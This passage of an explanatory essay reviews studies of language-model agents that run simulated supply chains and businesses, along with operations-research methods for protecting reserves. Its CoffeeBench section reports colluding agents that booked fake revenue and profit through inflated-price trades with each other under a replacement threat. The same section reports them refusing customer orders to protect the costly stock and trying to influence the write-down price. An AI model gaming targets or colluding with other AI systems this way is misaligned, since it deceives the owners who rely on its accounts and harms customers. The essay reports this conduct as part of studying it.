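None of these tests shows how an agent builds a reserve against a particular disruption. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) studies this by adding a port and a storm to the beer game. An overseas factory ships through the port to an importer, which supplies a wholesaler, which supplies a retailer. Consumers want 0 to 8 units a day, with an average of 4. An order takes two days to reach the supplier, and the goods take two more days to arrive. Each unit in stock costs 0.5 a day, and each unit that a customer is waiting for costs 1. Each company has its own agent, which sees only that company's records. In any one run, all four agents use the same model and aim to minimize the total cost for the whole chain.

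On day 11 of 40, every company receives a warning that a typhoon has a 50 percent chance of closing the port for about three days. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70 percent or lowers it to 30 percent. On day 16, the port authority announces whether the port will close. If it closes, it stays shut from day 17 to day 19 and then needs about 12 days to clear the backlog. The stated probabilities are correct, so half of the first warnings are false alarms. The importer has only two days to build stock after the first warning, because orders placed after day 12 can't get through before the port closes.

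Joo and colleagues compared the agents with an order-up-to policy that keeps each company's stock lean. The importer's target is 20 units in stock and on order, of which 16 cover expected demand until the next order arrives and 4 are spare. During a warning, the policy raises the importer's target:

extra stock = k × chance of closure × 3 days × 4 units a day

When k is 1, the extra stock equals the expected shortage, which is 6 units for a 50 percent warning. The researchers tried a range of values on 1,000 random demand sequences. A k of 0.5 worked best, lowering the average cost by 6.3 in a chain that costs about 650 to run. A k of 1 brought no benefit, and a k of 4 raised the cost by 111. The agents therefore had much more to lose by overreacting to the warning than they could gain by using it well.

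The researchers then ran four language models on 10 of the demand sequences, all at low reasoning effort. The table's benchmark is the order-up-to policy, with k set to 1 for the last two columns. Extra orders are those that all four companies placed on days 11 to 15 when the update raised the risk.

| Model running the chain | Cost in normal weather | Added by a closure without an early warning | Extra units ordered after the warning | Average effect of the warning on cost |
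|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 593 | 55 | 14 | 2 lower |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 (4% higher) | 47 | 13 | 17 higher |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 (16% higher) | 37 | 26 | 26 higher |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 (44% higher) | 15 | 47 | 62 higher |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 (77% higher) | 14 | 33 | 169 higher |

The Opus and Sonnet chains cost more than the benchmark in normal weather, mainly because they held more stock. The stock did protect them when the port closed. A closure without an early warning added 15 to the cost of the Opus chain and 55 to the cost of the benchmark. But the Opus chain paid an extra 259 in normal weather to save that 40, so it would have lost money on the stock even if the port had closed in every run. The Sonnet chain paid 458 to save 41. The game assumes that the closure is short and that customers wait, and the stock would have been worth more if the closure had lasted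 for weeks or customers had left.

The early warning raised costs on average for all four models, even in the runs where the port did close. Costs rose on all 10 demand sequences for Opus and Sonnet, but on only 5 for Terra and 7 for Sol, so the average increases for Terra and Sol could be due to chance.

### Why stocking up everywhere backfires

Only the importer gets its goods through the port, so only the importer has a good reason to build stock. When Joo and colleagues made all four benchmark companies follow the buffer rule, with k set to 1, the warning raised the chain's average cost by 63. When only the importer followed it, the average cost rose by 0.9.

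The retailer and the wholesaler can stock up only by taking goods from the companies above them, and the importer can't replace those goods once the port closes. A shortage of one unit-day means that a customer waits one day for one unit. After a correct warning, stocking up everywhere cut the retailer's shortage from 66 to 38 unit-days but raised the importer's from 108 to 147. Extra storage at the retailer and the factory cost another 65. Altogether, the chain paid 78 more than it would have without a warning.

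Most of the language-model chains did the same thing. Under Sol, Opus and Sonnet, the retailers and wholesalers each ordered 2 to 10 extra units, although every prompt explained where the port was. A retailer run by Sonnet wrote that a possible closure "argues for ordering slightly above the mean demand". The agent had been told to minimize the cost of all four companies, but its reasoning would be reasonable for a shop minimizing its own.

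Sonnet did worst because it ordered too late. The amount of extra stock doesn't explain the result, since Opus ordered more. If the benchmark had made extra orders as large as Sonnet's, the warning would have cost it between 23 and 37, compared with 169 for Sonnet. Sonnet placed only 27 percent of its extra orders on days 11 and 12, when the importer's orders could still get through. From day 16 to day 19, its four companies ordered 31 more units than in the same closure without a warning, while the other three models ordered less. Sonnet's wholesaler kept drawing on an importer that couldn't restock, and the importer's shortage tripled.

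To find out why, Joo and colleagues estimated how much each agent cut its orders when more goods were already on the way. An agent that fully counts those goods treats a unit on order like a unit in the stockroom. The Terra, Sol and Opus agents counted between 47 and 90 percent of the goods on order. Sonnet's agents counted at most 27 percent, less than the 34 percent that people counted in a well-known beer-game experiment. Two of Sonnet's agents ordered more when more goods were on the way.

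The agents also did poorly at reversing a decision. When the update lowered the risk to 30 percent, the benchmark ordered 1.9 units less than usual that day. Terra ordered about as much as usual, and the other three models still ordered extra. By then most of the surplus was already on order, and the game doesn't allow cancellations.

These results come from one wording of the prompt, 10 demand sequences and a low reasoning setting. More reasoning might help an agent count correctly. The prompt listed stock in hand and goods on order as separate numbers. Joo and colleagues suggest adding them up for the agent, which would be an easy way to test whether the counting error causes the losses.

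### Noticing a problem and paying too much to fix it

An agent could hold the wrong amount because it misreads the situation or because it responds badly to a situation it understands. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, separated the two by making agents write down what they believed before each order. The agents managed an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Hidden problems could develop, such as a failing supplier or a congested port, and the weekly reports gave only unreliable signs of them. Deb and Krishnan ran Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 on 50 scenarios and scored them on the cost they saved:

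skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) ÷ (cost of simple rule − cost of reference program)

The simple rule is an order-up-to policy that ignores every sign of trouble. The reference program receives the same reports as the agents and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but it has the advantage of being given the simulation's true probabilities.

All four models identified 84 to 88 percent of the hidden problems, usually within a week. But their skill scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62, and two of them did worse than the rule that ignored the signs.

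Some of the errors were holding too little stock. When weeks of port congestion coincided with rising demand, every model ran out of stock in 34 to 43 percent of the troubled weeks it had correctly diagnosed. Part of that is unavoidable, because the worst weeks are also the easiest to recognize. But the two models with the lowest skill ran out least often in the weeks they had diagnosed, and they seem to have lost money by paying more for protection than it was worth. Air freight cost 15 dollars a unit, sea freight cost 4, and a missed sale cost 20, so paying the extra 11 dollars for air freight made sense only if a shortage was more likely than not.

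Newer models have not clearly fixed this in broader tasks. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated 20 vending machines, and four of five recent agents earned less than a set of conventional ordering rules. Agents that run whole shops and cafés have also over-ordered.

In these tests, agents often chose the wrong size, place or time for a buffer, and the error was frequently too much stock. An agent that regarded all stock as waste would instead have kept less than the formula when shortages were expensive, and would have had no reason to add stock at a retailer that the typhoon couldn't cut off. But nearly all of these agents had instructions that assigned a cost to running out as well as to holding stock. An agent whose instructions include only the cost of holding stock might err as badly by holding too little, and none of these experiments tested that.

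## Do AI agents that run whole businesses keep reserves?

Some agents keep reserves, but in recent simulations many ran out of cash, and a few finished with plenty of cash and no customers. An agent can trade one kind of slack for another. It can protect its cash by neglecting customer support, or spend the cash on growth and have nothing left for a downturn. Its choice depends partly on how testers score its performance.

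In 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge had GPT-4o run a simulated car company. It did better than human players on most measures, but the simulated board fired it sooner after market shocks. Senior executives who played the same game had a similar problem. GPT-4o is now a very old model, and later tests track money in more detail.

### A lender that needed cash before a downturn

In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. Their test, EnterpriseArena, starts the company with 15 million dollars in cash and no debt. Each month the agent can look up information up to 20 times, then takes one action. It can close the books, which produces accurate accounts, ask for new capital, or do nothing. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero.

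An agent that needs money has to ask early, because investors or lenders may refuse, and those who agree provide 70 to 100 percent of the amount requested, one to six months later. The simulated economy follows real historical data with the dates disguised. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when conditions turned bad.

Han and colleagues report that 16 percent of runs lasted all 132 months. That figure seems to exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half of its runs. The table shows averages, in millions of dollars, for two human finance professionals and some of the 11 models.

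| Who ran the finances | Runs survived | Capital raised | Highest cash balance | Months spent closing the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 100% | 207 | 181 | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 92 | 100 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 62 | 54 | 10% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 73 | 78 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 26 | 52 | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0% | 9 | 44 | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 2 | 39 | 1% |

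The five models that never survived each raised less than 12 million dollars on average, while the other six each raised at least 25 million. Survival itself explains part of this gap, because a company that lasts longer has more time to raise money. Accurate accounts seem to have mattered less. Mistral-Small-24B closed the books in a fifth of its months and never survived, while Qwen3.5-397B never closed them and survived one run in five.

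Han and colleagues describe two failed runs. In one, GPT-5.4 correctly identified in the first month that new loans use up cash long before the interest arrives. Then it ran a forecast that showed cash rising, and it stopped treating this as a risk. Cash rose to 40 million dollars by month 24, apparently because borrowers repaid old loans faster than the company made new ones. It then fell to 1.9 million, recovered to 15 million by month 52, and fell again. In month 58 the company had about 550,000 dollars left, but the agent wrote that cash was a healthy 6.3 million, which was the previous month's balance. The company ran out of money a month later.

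In that last decline, cash fell by about $3.6 million a month. To be sure of getting new money in time, the agent would have needed to ask while it still had about $22 million, even if investors agreed at once. If it had asked with $15 million left, the money would have had about a two-in-three chance of arriving before the cash ran out.

Unlike GPT-5.4, which had stopped checking its reserve, Qwen3.5-397B forecast cash flow repeatedly, but it kept planning for growth while the loan book shrank. It requested emergency funds too late, in month 33, when it had $261,000 left. Neither model seems to have decided that a small reserve was enough.

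These failures are more striking because a large reserve cost almost nothing under the scoring rule:

score = 5 × last year's revenue + cash − 5,000 dollars × number of look-ups

The formula doesn't subtract the company's debt or adjust for the number of new shares sold, so each dollar raised from new shares and left in the bank adds a dollar to the score. The human professionals' scores averaged 152 million dollars, about 90 percent of which was cash. They had raised 131 million dollars by selling shares. Jensen, who thought spare cash tempts managers to waste it, would probably object to a test that rewards them for stockpiling it. Still, GPT-5.4 avoided selling shares to prevent "unnecessary dilution", which the score ignored.

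### Saving cash while the company shrinks

Holding on to cash was a poor strategy in a test where the company had to build its business from nothing. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had 16 models run a simulated subscription-software company for 500 days in *CEO-BENCH*. The models set prices, advertise, buy computing capacity, pay for customer support and improve the product. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, goes bankrupt if its balance falls below zero, and is scored on its cash at the end.

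Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Three models survived all three of their runs but lost most of their starting cash each time. In their best runs, Qwen 3.7 Max finished with 37 percent of its starting cash, Gemini 3.5 Flash with 8 percent and Kimi K2.6 with 4 percent.

| Manager | Bankrupt runs | Cash after best run (dollars) | What happened in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no language model | Not reported | 15.8 million | Steady spending on one customer group |
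| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | 12.6 million | A modest customer base lasted into the final week |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | 11.3 million | Fast growth, then no customers by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 2.4 million | Early growth, then no customers from partway through |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 of 3 | 0.07 million | Early spending cuts, then waiting |

Claude Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of an agent that hoarded cash. It repeatedly chose in its notes to spend less, wait and protect its money. It still lost 93 percent of its starting cash, because its few customers brought in too little income to cover its costs.

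Opus 4.8 tried many things at first, built up a cushion of cash and then became passive. Chen and colleagues call this later phase harvesting, or collecting money from existing customers while doing little to replace them.

In its best run, Fable 5 let its cash fall to about 626,000 dollars by day 30 while it paid for advertising, product development, capacity and operations. An agent that cut those costs to protect its balance would have given up the later growth. Chen and colleagues therefore call preserving cash in the short run "an unreliable proxy for success". But spending freely was dangerous too. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.3 million dollars in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two.

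### What happened to capacity, support and research?

In the simulator, neglect is profitable at first because its costs come later, as they do when a factory skips maintenance. An agent that cuts support spending saves cash that day. Customers' problems then stay open longer, and each extra day lowers the quality they perceive. They decide whether to cancel only when their next bill comes, so revenue may not fall until weeks later. Cancellations also damage the company's reputation, so new customers arrive more slowly.

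In the simulator, quality suffers only when a company's computing use exceeds its capacity, and the penalty grows with the excess. A company running at 95 percent of capacity delivers the same quality as one at 60 percent, unless a surge in demand pushes it over the limit. The simulator therefore lacks the long waits that queueing theory predicts just below full use.

Chen and colleagues don't break down capacity or support spending by model, so their results don't show how far each agent cut these buffers. They report how agents divided their development budgets. Fable 5 put 88 percent into improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors copy more slowly. Opus 4.8 put in 51 percent, and Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in all three runs, put in 11 percent. These shares show how well the agents chose their projects, not how much they spent, so an agent could put 88 percent of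 a tiny budget into the right improvements and still neglect its product.

Support spending near the end is rarely visible, but on day 469 Fable 5 wrote a script to forecast the company's cash for the last five weeks. The forecast assumed that operations spending, which pays for support and reliability, would fall from $35,000 to $7,000 a week while the cost of capacity stayed the same. An 80 percent cut would worry an owner who planned to keep the company, but most of the damage would come too late to affect the score of an agent judged only on its final cash.

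### Why did a simple rule do better?

The fixed rule finished with more cash than any language model. It set prices once and focused on one customer group. It spent $6,000 a day on product development for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. Its spending on operations rose with the number of subscribers.

The rule also kept two explicit buffers, one of capacity and one of cash. Each week it moved capacity at most one step toward the cheapest level at which recent average use would fill no more than 80 percent. If cash fell to $100,000, it would stop spending on advertising and development but keep paying for operations and capacity. An agent reacting hastily to a cash shortage might well do the reverse and cut support first.

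The test doesn't show that the rule won because of its buffers. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rule on the same random seed as the agents' runs and reported the best one. They also let the rule use the simulator's table of which advertising channel worked best, which the agents had to work out from sales data. Every version had the 80 percent target, so there is no comparison with a leaner one. Raising the cash floor to 300,000 dollars made no difference, presumably because cash never fell that low.

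The rule's success shows that a company could keep spare capacity, invest steadily and still earn more than the agents did. Even so, the rule finished with far less than the maximum, which Chen and colleagues loosely estimate at about 2.2 billion dollars.

### Lean companies in a competitive market

Newer models did better against a fixed rule in a different market. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had eight companies compete for the same customers for 500 simulated days. Each company started with $500,000 in cash and some stock. Its score was its final cash plus what its stock would fetch in a quick sale, minus the same total at the start. Each manager ran a company 24 times.

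| Manager | Average score (dollars) | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 116,900 | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98,400 | 0 of 24 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8,000 | 0 of 24 |
| Fixed rule | −47,300 | 0 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −114,500 | 1 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −119,800 | 0 of 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159,300 | 3 of 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314,400 | 3 of 24 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −434,900 | 9 of 24 |

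Of the 216 companies, 16 went bankrupt and 145 lost money. The low bankruptcy rate doesn't mean that the agents were prudent, because the starting cash would cover the basic overheads for 1,250 days, two and a half times the length of the game. A company could fail only by spending too much on other things.

Yan and colleagues found that the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, repeatedly trimmed inventory and unused capacity. Its stock would have fetched $16,000 at the start and an average of about $1,100 at the end. Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, sold more, and cut capacity when demand weakened.

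Some of what Astra cut was probably waste. Each company starts with enough stock for 20 days at full initial capacity, and the fixed rule also aimed for only a quarter of that. Under one of the three random seeds, Yan and colleagues replaced agents with a company that kept its original policies. That company charged the same prices as the fixed rule but earned roughly $100,000 to $145,000 less. Lower stock can explain only part of the difference, because the rule also spent money on advertising, development and support.

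But thin buffers cost a company little in the simulated market. If a company spends nothing on reliability and goes from using 75 percent of its capacity to 100 percent, its failure rate rises from 3 percent of units to about 3.4 percent under the simulator's formula. At 60 units a day, the extra repairs cost less than 3 dollars a day. The next level of capacity costs 12,000 dollars to build and adds 130 dollars a day in overheads. A company that has enough capacity for its orders would therefore lose money by buying more just to reduce failures.

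Suppliers in this market always deliver on a fixed schedule, five to ten days after an order. Demand varies and sometimes rises by more than a third, so some stock is useful, but no flooded road or failed supplier can interrupt deliveries. Astra's trimming earned money under these conditions, and nobody knows whether Astra would have kept more stock if such disruptions were possible.

### What the score leaves out

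A company's score can hide how much of its capability is left. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its best CEO-Bench run with 11.3 million dollars and no customers. Fable 5 finished with 12.6 million and had about 7,000 subscribers on day 469, according to its own script. A buyer might see a large difference between an empty company and a working one, but the score records only the gap in cash. (The customers may not have been worth a fortune. The same script's central forecast was that the company would add only about 8,500 dollars in the following week.)

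If an agent is scored on its final cash, investments also stop paying off after a certain date. Suppose an improvement costs 30,000 dollars, takes 30 days to have any effect and then brings in 500 dollars a day. It needs 60 days of returns to cover its cost, so in a 500-day game it raises the score only if the agent buys it before day 410. On day 450, an agent trying to maximize its score would refuse the improvement, even though an owner who expected to run the company for another ten years would buy it.

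| Test | What the score counts | What counts for nothing at the end |
|---|---|---|
| EnterpriseArena | Cash, and five times the last year's revenue | Debt still owed, and the number of new shares |
| CEO-Bench | Cash | Customers, reputation, product quality and capacity |
| CEO Arena | Gain in cash and in the resale value of stock | Capacity, knowledge, goodwill and unfinished projects |

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their rule discourages late investment, and they told the agents so in the instructions. The largest research project in their market takes about 150 days, so one started after day 350 will probably finish too late to have any effect.

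Scoring agents on cash gives them a reason to run the company down in the last weeks of the game, but Opus 4.8 started far too early for that to justify its neglect. It lost all its customers with much of the game left and finished with less than a fifth of Fable 5's cash. The scoring rule may have contributed, but Chen and colleagues didn't try another one, so they can't separate its effect from that of poor planning.

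In some businesses, cash is a better guide. Vending-Bench 2, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, gives an agent 500 dollars and a year to run a vending-machine business. Chen and colleagues cite an average final balance of about 5,700 dollars for Claude Fable 5 over five runs. Its balance grew steadily after some early trouble. Money spent on snacks soon comes back as sales, so an agent's income falls quickly if it stops restocking. In a software company, an agent can neglect the product for weeks before the cash balance shows it.

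Testers could give capability a value in these tests by adding an estimate of what the remaining business is worth, as EnterpriseArena does with revenue, although an agent might then neglect something else to chase revenue. They could also avoid telling the agent when the game ends. If the company has a 1 percent chance of closing each day, an agent always expects about another 100 days of business, so it never reaches a known final week in which support is worthless.

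### Stock that nobody could use

Performance targets can also distort what a reserve means. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee supply chain with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers, each run by its own agent. In the main test, a model ran one roaster for 90 days and tried to maximize its net income. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned about $15,900 and GPT-6 Astra about $14,400. Five of the eight models beat a rule-based roaster, which earned about $3,200. None of the tested agents traded with the rival roaster when they had no target to meet.

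Then Sugiura and colleagues gave both roasters a target that no model had reached in a 30-day run, and threatened to replace them if they missed it. In one version, the target was $20,000 in revenue. The researchers told the agents in their instructions that profit, costs and the health of the balance sheet were irrelevant to their evaluation.

GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster and proposed that the two companies sell each other coffee at absurd prices so that both could book the revenue. They made such a trade in all three runs when the rival was run by another copy of Astra or by Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in two of three when it was run by Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time.

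In another version, the agents had to reach $8,000 of net income. Two copies of Astra each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. Each company booked almost $12,000 of profit, because under accounting rules a sale counts when the goods arrive, but purchased stock isn't an expense until the company uses or sells it.

If a roaster used its 12,000-dollar kilogram, the cost would wipe out the profit. One of the two companies therefore protected its stock instead of using it to keep serving customers. It turned away both retailers' orders for roasted coffee because roasting would have used up the expensive lot first.

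An owner who checked only the accounts would have seen a large inventory and a healthy profit. Counting the reserve in kilograms or days of sales would have exposed the problem immediately. Inflated trades occurred in six of 12 runs, but in one of 12 when Sugiura and colleagues wrote unsold stock down to market prices at the end of the run. The two copies of Astra then looked for ways to influence the market price used in the write-down.

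Adding one sentence to the instructions, either an audit warning or a ban on fraud, eliminated the trades at inflated prices. The agents then pursued the target by other means, such as selling coffee below cost, which is legal but still uses up stock and cash to improve a number.

### A real shop and a real café

Andon Labs has also let AI agents run a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Between them, the two businesses bought too many candles, napkins and gloves, missed bread orders, and had hours when nobody was scheduled to work. Like the ordering agents that held stock in the wrong place or at the wrong time, they had too much of some things and too little of others.

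These errors may not be decisions about slack. An agent might buy extra napkins as a buffer, perhaps a bad one, because it expects a busy summer, or it might buy them by mistake because it has forgotten last week's order. The extra stock looks the same either way, so an owner would need to know how many napkins the agent believed it had when it placed the order.

A missed bread order is easier to interpret. A café can't stockpile fresh bread, so it has to order before the bakery's deadline every time. An agent that misses the deadline has probably made a mistake rather than decided that the café needs no bread. An hour without staff is probably a mistake too, since a manager who wanted to save on wages would normally schedule one person instead of two, or close early. Telling such an agent to value reserves more highly might only lead it to order more napkins. A reminder before the bakery's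 deadline, or a standing order that continues until somebody cancels it, would address the missed orders.

Limited memory may also have contributed to failures in the simulations. EnterpriseArena clears an agent's conversation every month and CEO-Bench does so every week, so the agent has to rely on its own notes. In month 58, GPT-5.4 relied on an old figure for its bank balance, although it could have checked the current one with a single look-up.

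Two businesses are too few to show how often agents make these mistakes, and there was no human-run shop or café for comparison. Unlike the simulations, though, these businesses can't be restarted, and their mistakes affect real customers and staff. A customer who finds the café out of bread may not come back.

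## How can buffers be protected when an AI runs operations?

A business owner can change what an AI manager maximizes, how hard it searches for savings, or which decisions it may make alone. Each approach depends on someone knowing something that may not be in the AI's records, such as the cost of a week without deliveries.

| What the owner does | What somebody has to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
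| Adds the cost of disruptions to the objective | Roughly how often they happen and what they cost | The estimate comes from a quiet period |
| Limits the chance or size of large losses | Which bad outcomes are possible, and how likely they are | The list omits the one that happens |
| Plans for errors in the data | How far off each figure could be | Many figures go wrong together |
| Tests how long the firm could last without each supplier | Stock, other supplies and recovery times | Suppliers recover later than they promised |
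| Lets people or plants cover for each other | Which jobs can share people or machines | Everybody is busy at once |
| Has the program choose among ordinary actions | What competent people normally do | They normally keep no reserve |
| Gives a person the final decision | When the program is likely to be wrong | The person approves everything, or overrides good decisions |
| Sets a minimum reserve | Roughly how large a reserve is worth having | It protects waste, or nobody dares to use it |

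### Putting a price on disruptions

The most direct change is to add the expected loss from disruptions to the objective:

cost to minimize = running cost + chance of a disruption × loss if it happens

In the earlier example of a disruption with a 5 percent yearly chance, a program with this objective would keep the buffer, which costs 1,000 euros a year and saves 2,000 on average. The owner doesn't need to know the exact chance, because a buffer that saves 40,000 euros in a disruption is worth having whenever the yearly chance is above 2.5 percent (1,000 ÷ 40,000). An owner who is unsure whether the chance is 4 or 8 percent can keep the buffer either way. But an owner who can't tell whether it is 1 or 5 percent needs a better estimate, and two years of records without a disruption won't provide one.

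A learned policy has to be trained on simulations that include the disruption. At the true rate, the disruption would occur only once in twenty simulated years, which makes training slow. Engineers can instead simulate a disruption in half of the years, then weight each of those years by 0.1 and each quiet year by 1.9 to restore the correct averages. If they forget the weights, the policy will prepare for a disruption every other year and hold far too large a buffer.

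The language-model agents that placed orders in InventoryBench barely changed their stock when the cost of a shortage changed, even though they could read the costs in their instructions. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) instead has the language model interview the manager and enter the answers in a table, where anything still missing is marked "undefined". A conventional solver then calculates the ordering policy. In tests with a simulated manager, this method led to costs 32.1 percent lower than when GPT-4o chose the orders itself. GPT-4o did no better when it had all the correct figures, so its weakness was in the calculation.

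The table has rows for the cost of a shortage, the delivery time and the manager's tolerance for risk, but no separate row for how often a supplier fails. Unless somebody adds one, the solver could leave the firm unprotected against supplier failures even if the interview goes perfectly.

### Limiting large losses

A loss of 40,000 euros once in twenty years has the same yearly average as a loss of 2,000 euros every year. A shop with 30,000 euros in the bank could probably manage the yearly loss, but the single large one would close it.

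The owner can therefore ask for the cheapest plan that has at most a 1 percent chance of losing more than 30,000 euros in a year. Operations researchers call the 1 percent limit a *chance constraint*. It restricts how often losses exceed 30,000 euros, but not by how much. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) does reflect the size of extreme losses, because it is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent of years.

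For example, suppose five of 100 equally likely years bring a disruption. With no reserve, the shop loses 40,000 euros in each of those five. Spare stock in a cheap riverside warehouse costs 500 euros a year and covers four of the disruptions, but the fifth is a flood that destroys the warehouse and costs the shop 100,000 euros. Spare stock on higher ground costs 3,000 euros a year and covers all five.

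| Plan | Average yearly cost (euros) | Chance of losing more than 30,000 | Average cost in the worst 5% of years (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 2,000 | 5% | 40,000 |
| Riverside warehouse | 1,500 | 1% | 20,500 |
| Warehouse on higher ground | 3,000 | 0% | 3,000 |

A program that minimizes average cost chooses the riverside warehouse, even if it also has to meet the 1 percent limit. If it has to keep CVaR below 10,000 euros, it chooses the higher ground, and the owner pays 1,500 euros a year more on average to avoid a loss that would close the shop.

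Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that a program with a list of scenarios can minimize CVaR by linear programming, a standard method in planning software. Compiling the list is harder. Twenty years of records contain only one year in the worst 5 percent, so somebody has to invent more scenarios and assign each a probability. If nobody thinks to include a flood, the calculation leaves out the losses it would cause.

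### Planning for wrong figures

An optimized plan can fail just because a figure was slightly wrong. Lecture slides from Stanford describe simulations of a standard test problem called PILOT4, in which the figures in one constraint could be off by up to 0.1 percent. The optimized plan broke that constraint in half of the 1,000 simulations. In 18 percent of the simulations, it missed the requirement by more than one and a half times the required amount. Margin costs money, so an optimizer tends to meet its tightest constraints exactly, and then any error in the wrong direction breaks them.

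*Robust optimization* looks for the best plan that still works when the figures vary within set ranges. The most cautious version assumes that every figure takes its worst value at once, which can be very expensive. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2004) instead let the planner choose how many figures, Γ (gamma), may take their worst values at once. The plan must still work whichever figures those are.

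Take a warehouse with 100 jobs a day that each take an hour on average, give or take up to 12 minutes. The rule becomes

hours to roster = 100 + Γ × 0.2

With Γ at 0, the warehouse rosters 100 hours and runs over on about half of all days. With Γ at 100, it rosters 120 hours and never runs over. With Γ at 20, it rosters 104 hours and runs over on fewer than 3 percent of days, provided the jobs vary independently and each is as likely to run long as short. Under those conditions, a 4 percent reserve protects nearly as well as a 20 percent reserve.

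That advantage disappears when the errors have a common cause. If the warehouse's scanners fail and every job takes 12 minutes longer, the work needs 120 hours and the roster is 16 hours short. The method also protects only against errors in figures already in the model, so a roster model with no entry for road closures won't set aside any time for them.

### Testing survival without probabilities

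A firm can calculate what it would lose if a supplier stopped, even though nobody can say how likely a fire is at each of several thousand suppliers. *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain* (Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) did this for Ford, which had 1,400 direct suppliers at about 4,400 sites. Ford's managers estimated that a traditional risk analysis of those sites would take two or three years and be obsolete by the end.

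The method compares two durations. *Time to recover* is how long a site would need to return to full operation after a disruption. *Time to survive* is how long the firm could carry on without any loss if that site stopped. In the simplest case,

time to survive = stock ÷ (daily use − daily supply from elsewhere)

If its main sensor supplier fails, a workshop that uses 100 sensors a day, has 300 in stock and can get 40 a day from a second supplier can keep running for 300 ÷ 60 = 5 days. That is long enough if the main supplier recovers in 3 days, as it expects to, but if recovery takes 10 days, the workshop will be 300 sensors short. The workshop also has enough paint for 60 days, and its only paint supplier expects to recover from a failure in 10. Even if that supplier took 30 days, half of the paint would be left. The workshop could therefore halve its paint stock and buy more sensors.

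Simchi-Levi and colleagues warn that suppliers may underestimate their recovery times. The researchers start with the sites where Ford would survive only briefly, because an error matters most there. A very long survival time suggests that the firm is holding too much stock, so the test can justify cutting a buffer as well as adding one.

In the full analysis, the software removes each site from the network for as long as it would take to recover and calculates Ford's best response, which may include moving stock, switching to other supplies or idling a plant. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 would have caused no loss if they had failed, and 408 would have caused a very large one, though the published results use disguised data. Some of the largest risks were at makers of cheap, standard parts, and the amount Ford spent at a site did not predict the damage its failure would do. Ford's buyers had given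 little attention to one cheap sensor that could have stopped a lot of production. Ford had also been monitoring more than 400 sites that posed hardly any risk.

The method assumes the firm responds perfectly, so real losses would probably be higher. It can also test failures at several sites at once, but 4,534 sites make more than 10 million pairs, so somebody has to choose which combinations to try. Ford also still has to judge how likely failures are when it decides which of the 408 most damaging sites are worth the cost of protection.

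An ordering program could apply the test as a rule that a part's survival time must exceed the recovery time plus an allowance. Unlike a risk estimate based on past disruptions, the rule doesn't weaken after a few quiet years.

### Making a reserve go further

Spare capacity is more useful if it can be moved to where it is needed. Jordan and Graves (1991), in *Principles on the Benefits of Manufacturing Process Flexibility*, simulated ten car plants, each able to build 100 units of one product. Demand for each product averaged 100 units with a standard deviation of 40. Expected sales were 853 units, because some plants had spare capacity while others could not meet demand. When every plant could build every product, expected sales rose to 954. That required 90 additional plant-product pairings, but ten well-chosen ones achieved more than 95 percent of the benefit.

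The ten pairings form a ring, which Jordan and Graves call a chain. Each plant can also build one neighbour's product, so the plants can help each other indirectly. A shop could do the same with four employees who normally run the till, the stockroom, the bakery counter and deliveries. The stockroom worker would learn the till, the baker the stockroom, the driver the bakery counter and the cashier deliveries. On a day with a long queue and no deliveries, the driver could take over the bakery counter, the baker could move to the stockroom and the stockroom worker could open a second till. Each employee would learn one extra job, making four in total, compared with twelve if everyone learned every job.

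Flexibility can replace some spare capacity, but not all of it. In a smaller example with two plants, making both flexible raised expected sales from 167 to 178 units, about as much as enlarging each plant by 15 percent. But if each plant can build only as much as the lowest possible demand, every plant is always full and flexibility adds nothing.

Jordan and Graves also assumed that demand for each product varies independently. In a store, though, flu can keep cashiers, stockroom staff and bakers home in the same week, leaving nobody to reassign. Their simulation leaves out the cost of making plants flexible, so it shows where flexibility is most useful but not how much to buy.

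### Optimizing less hard

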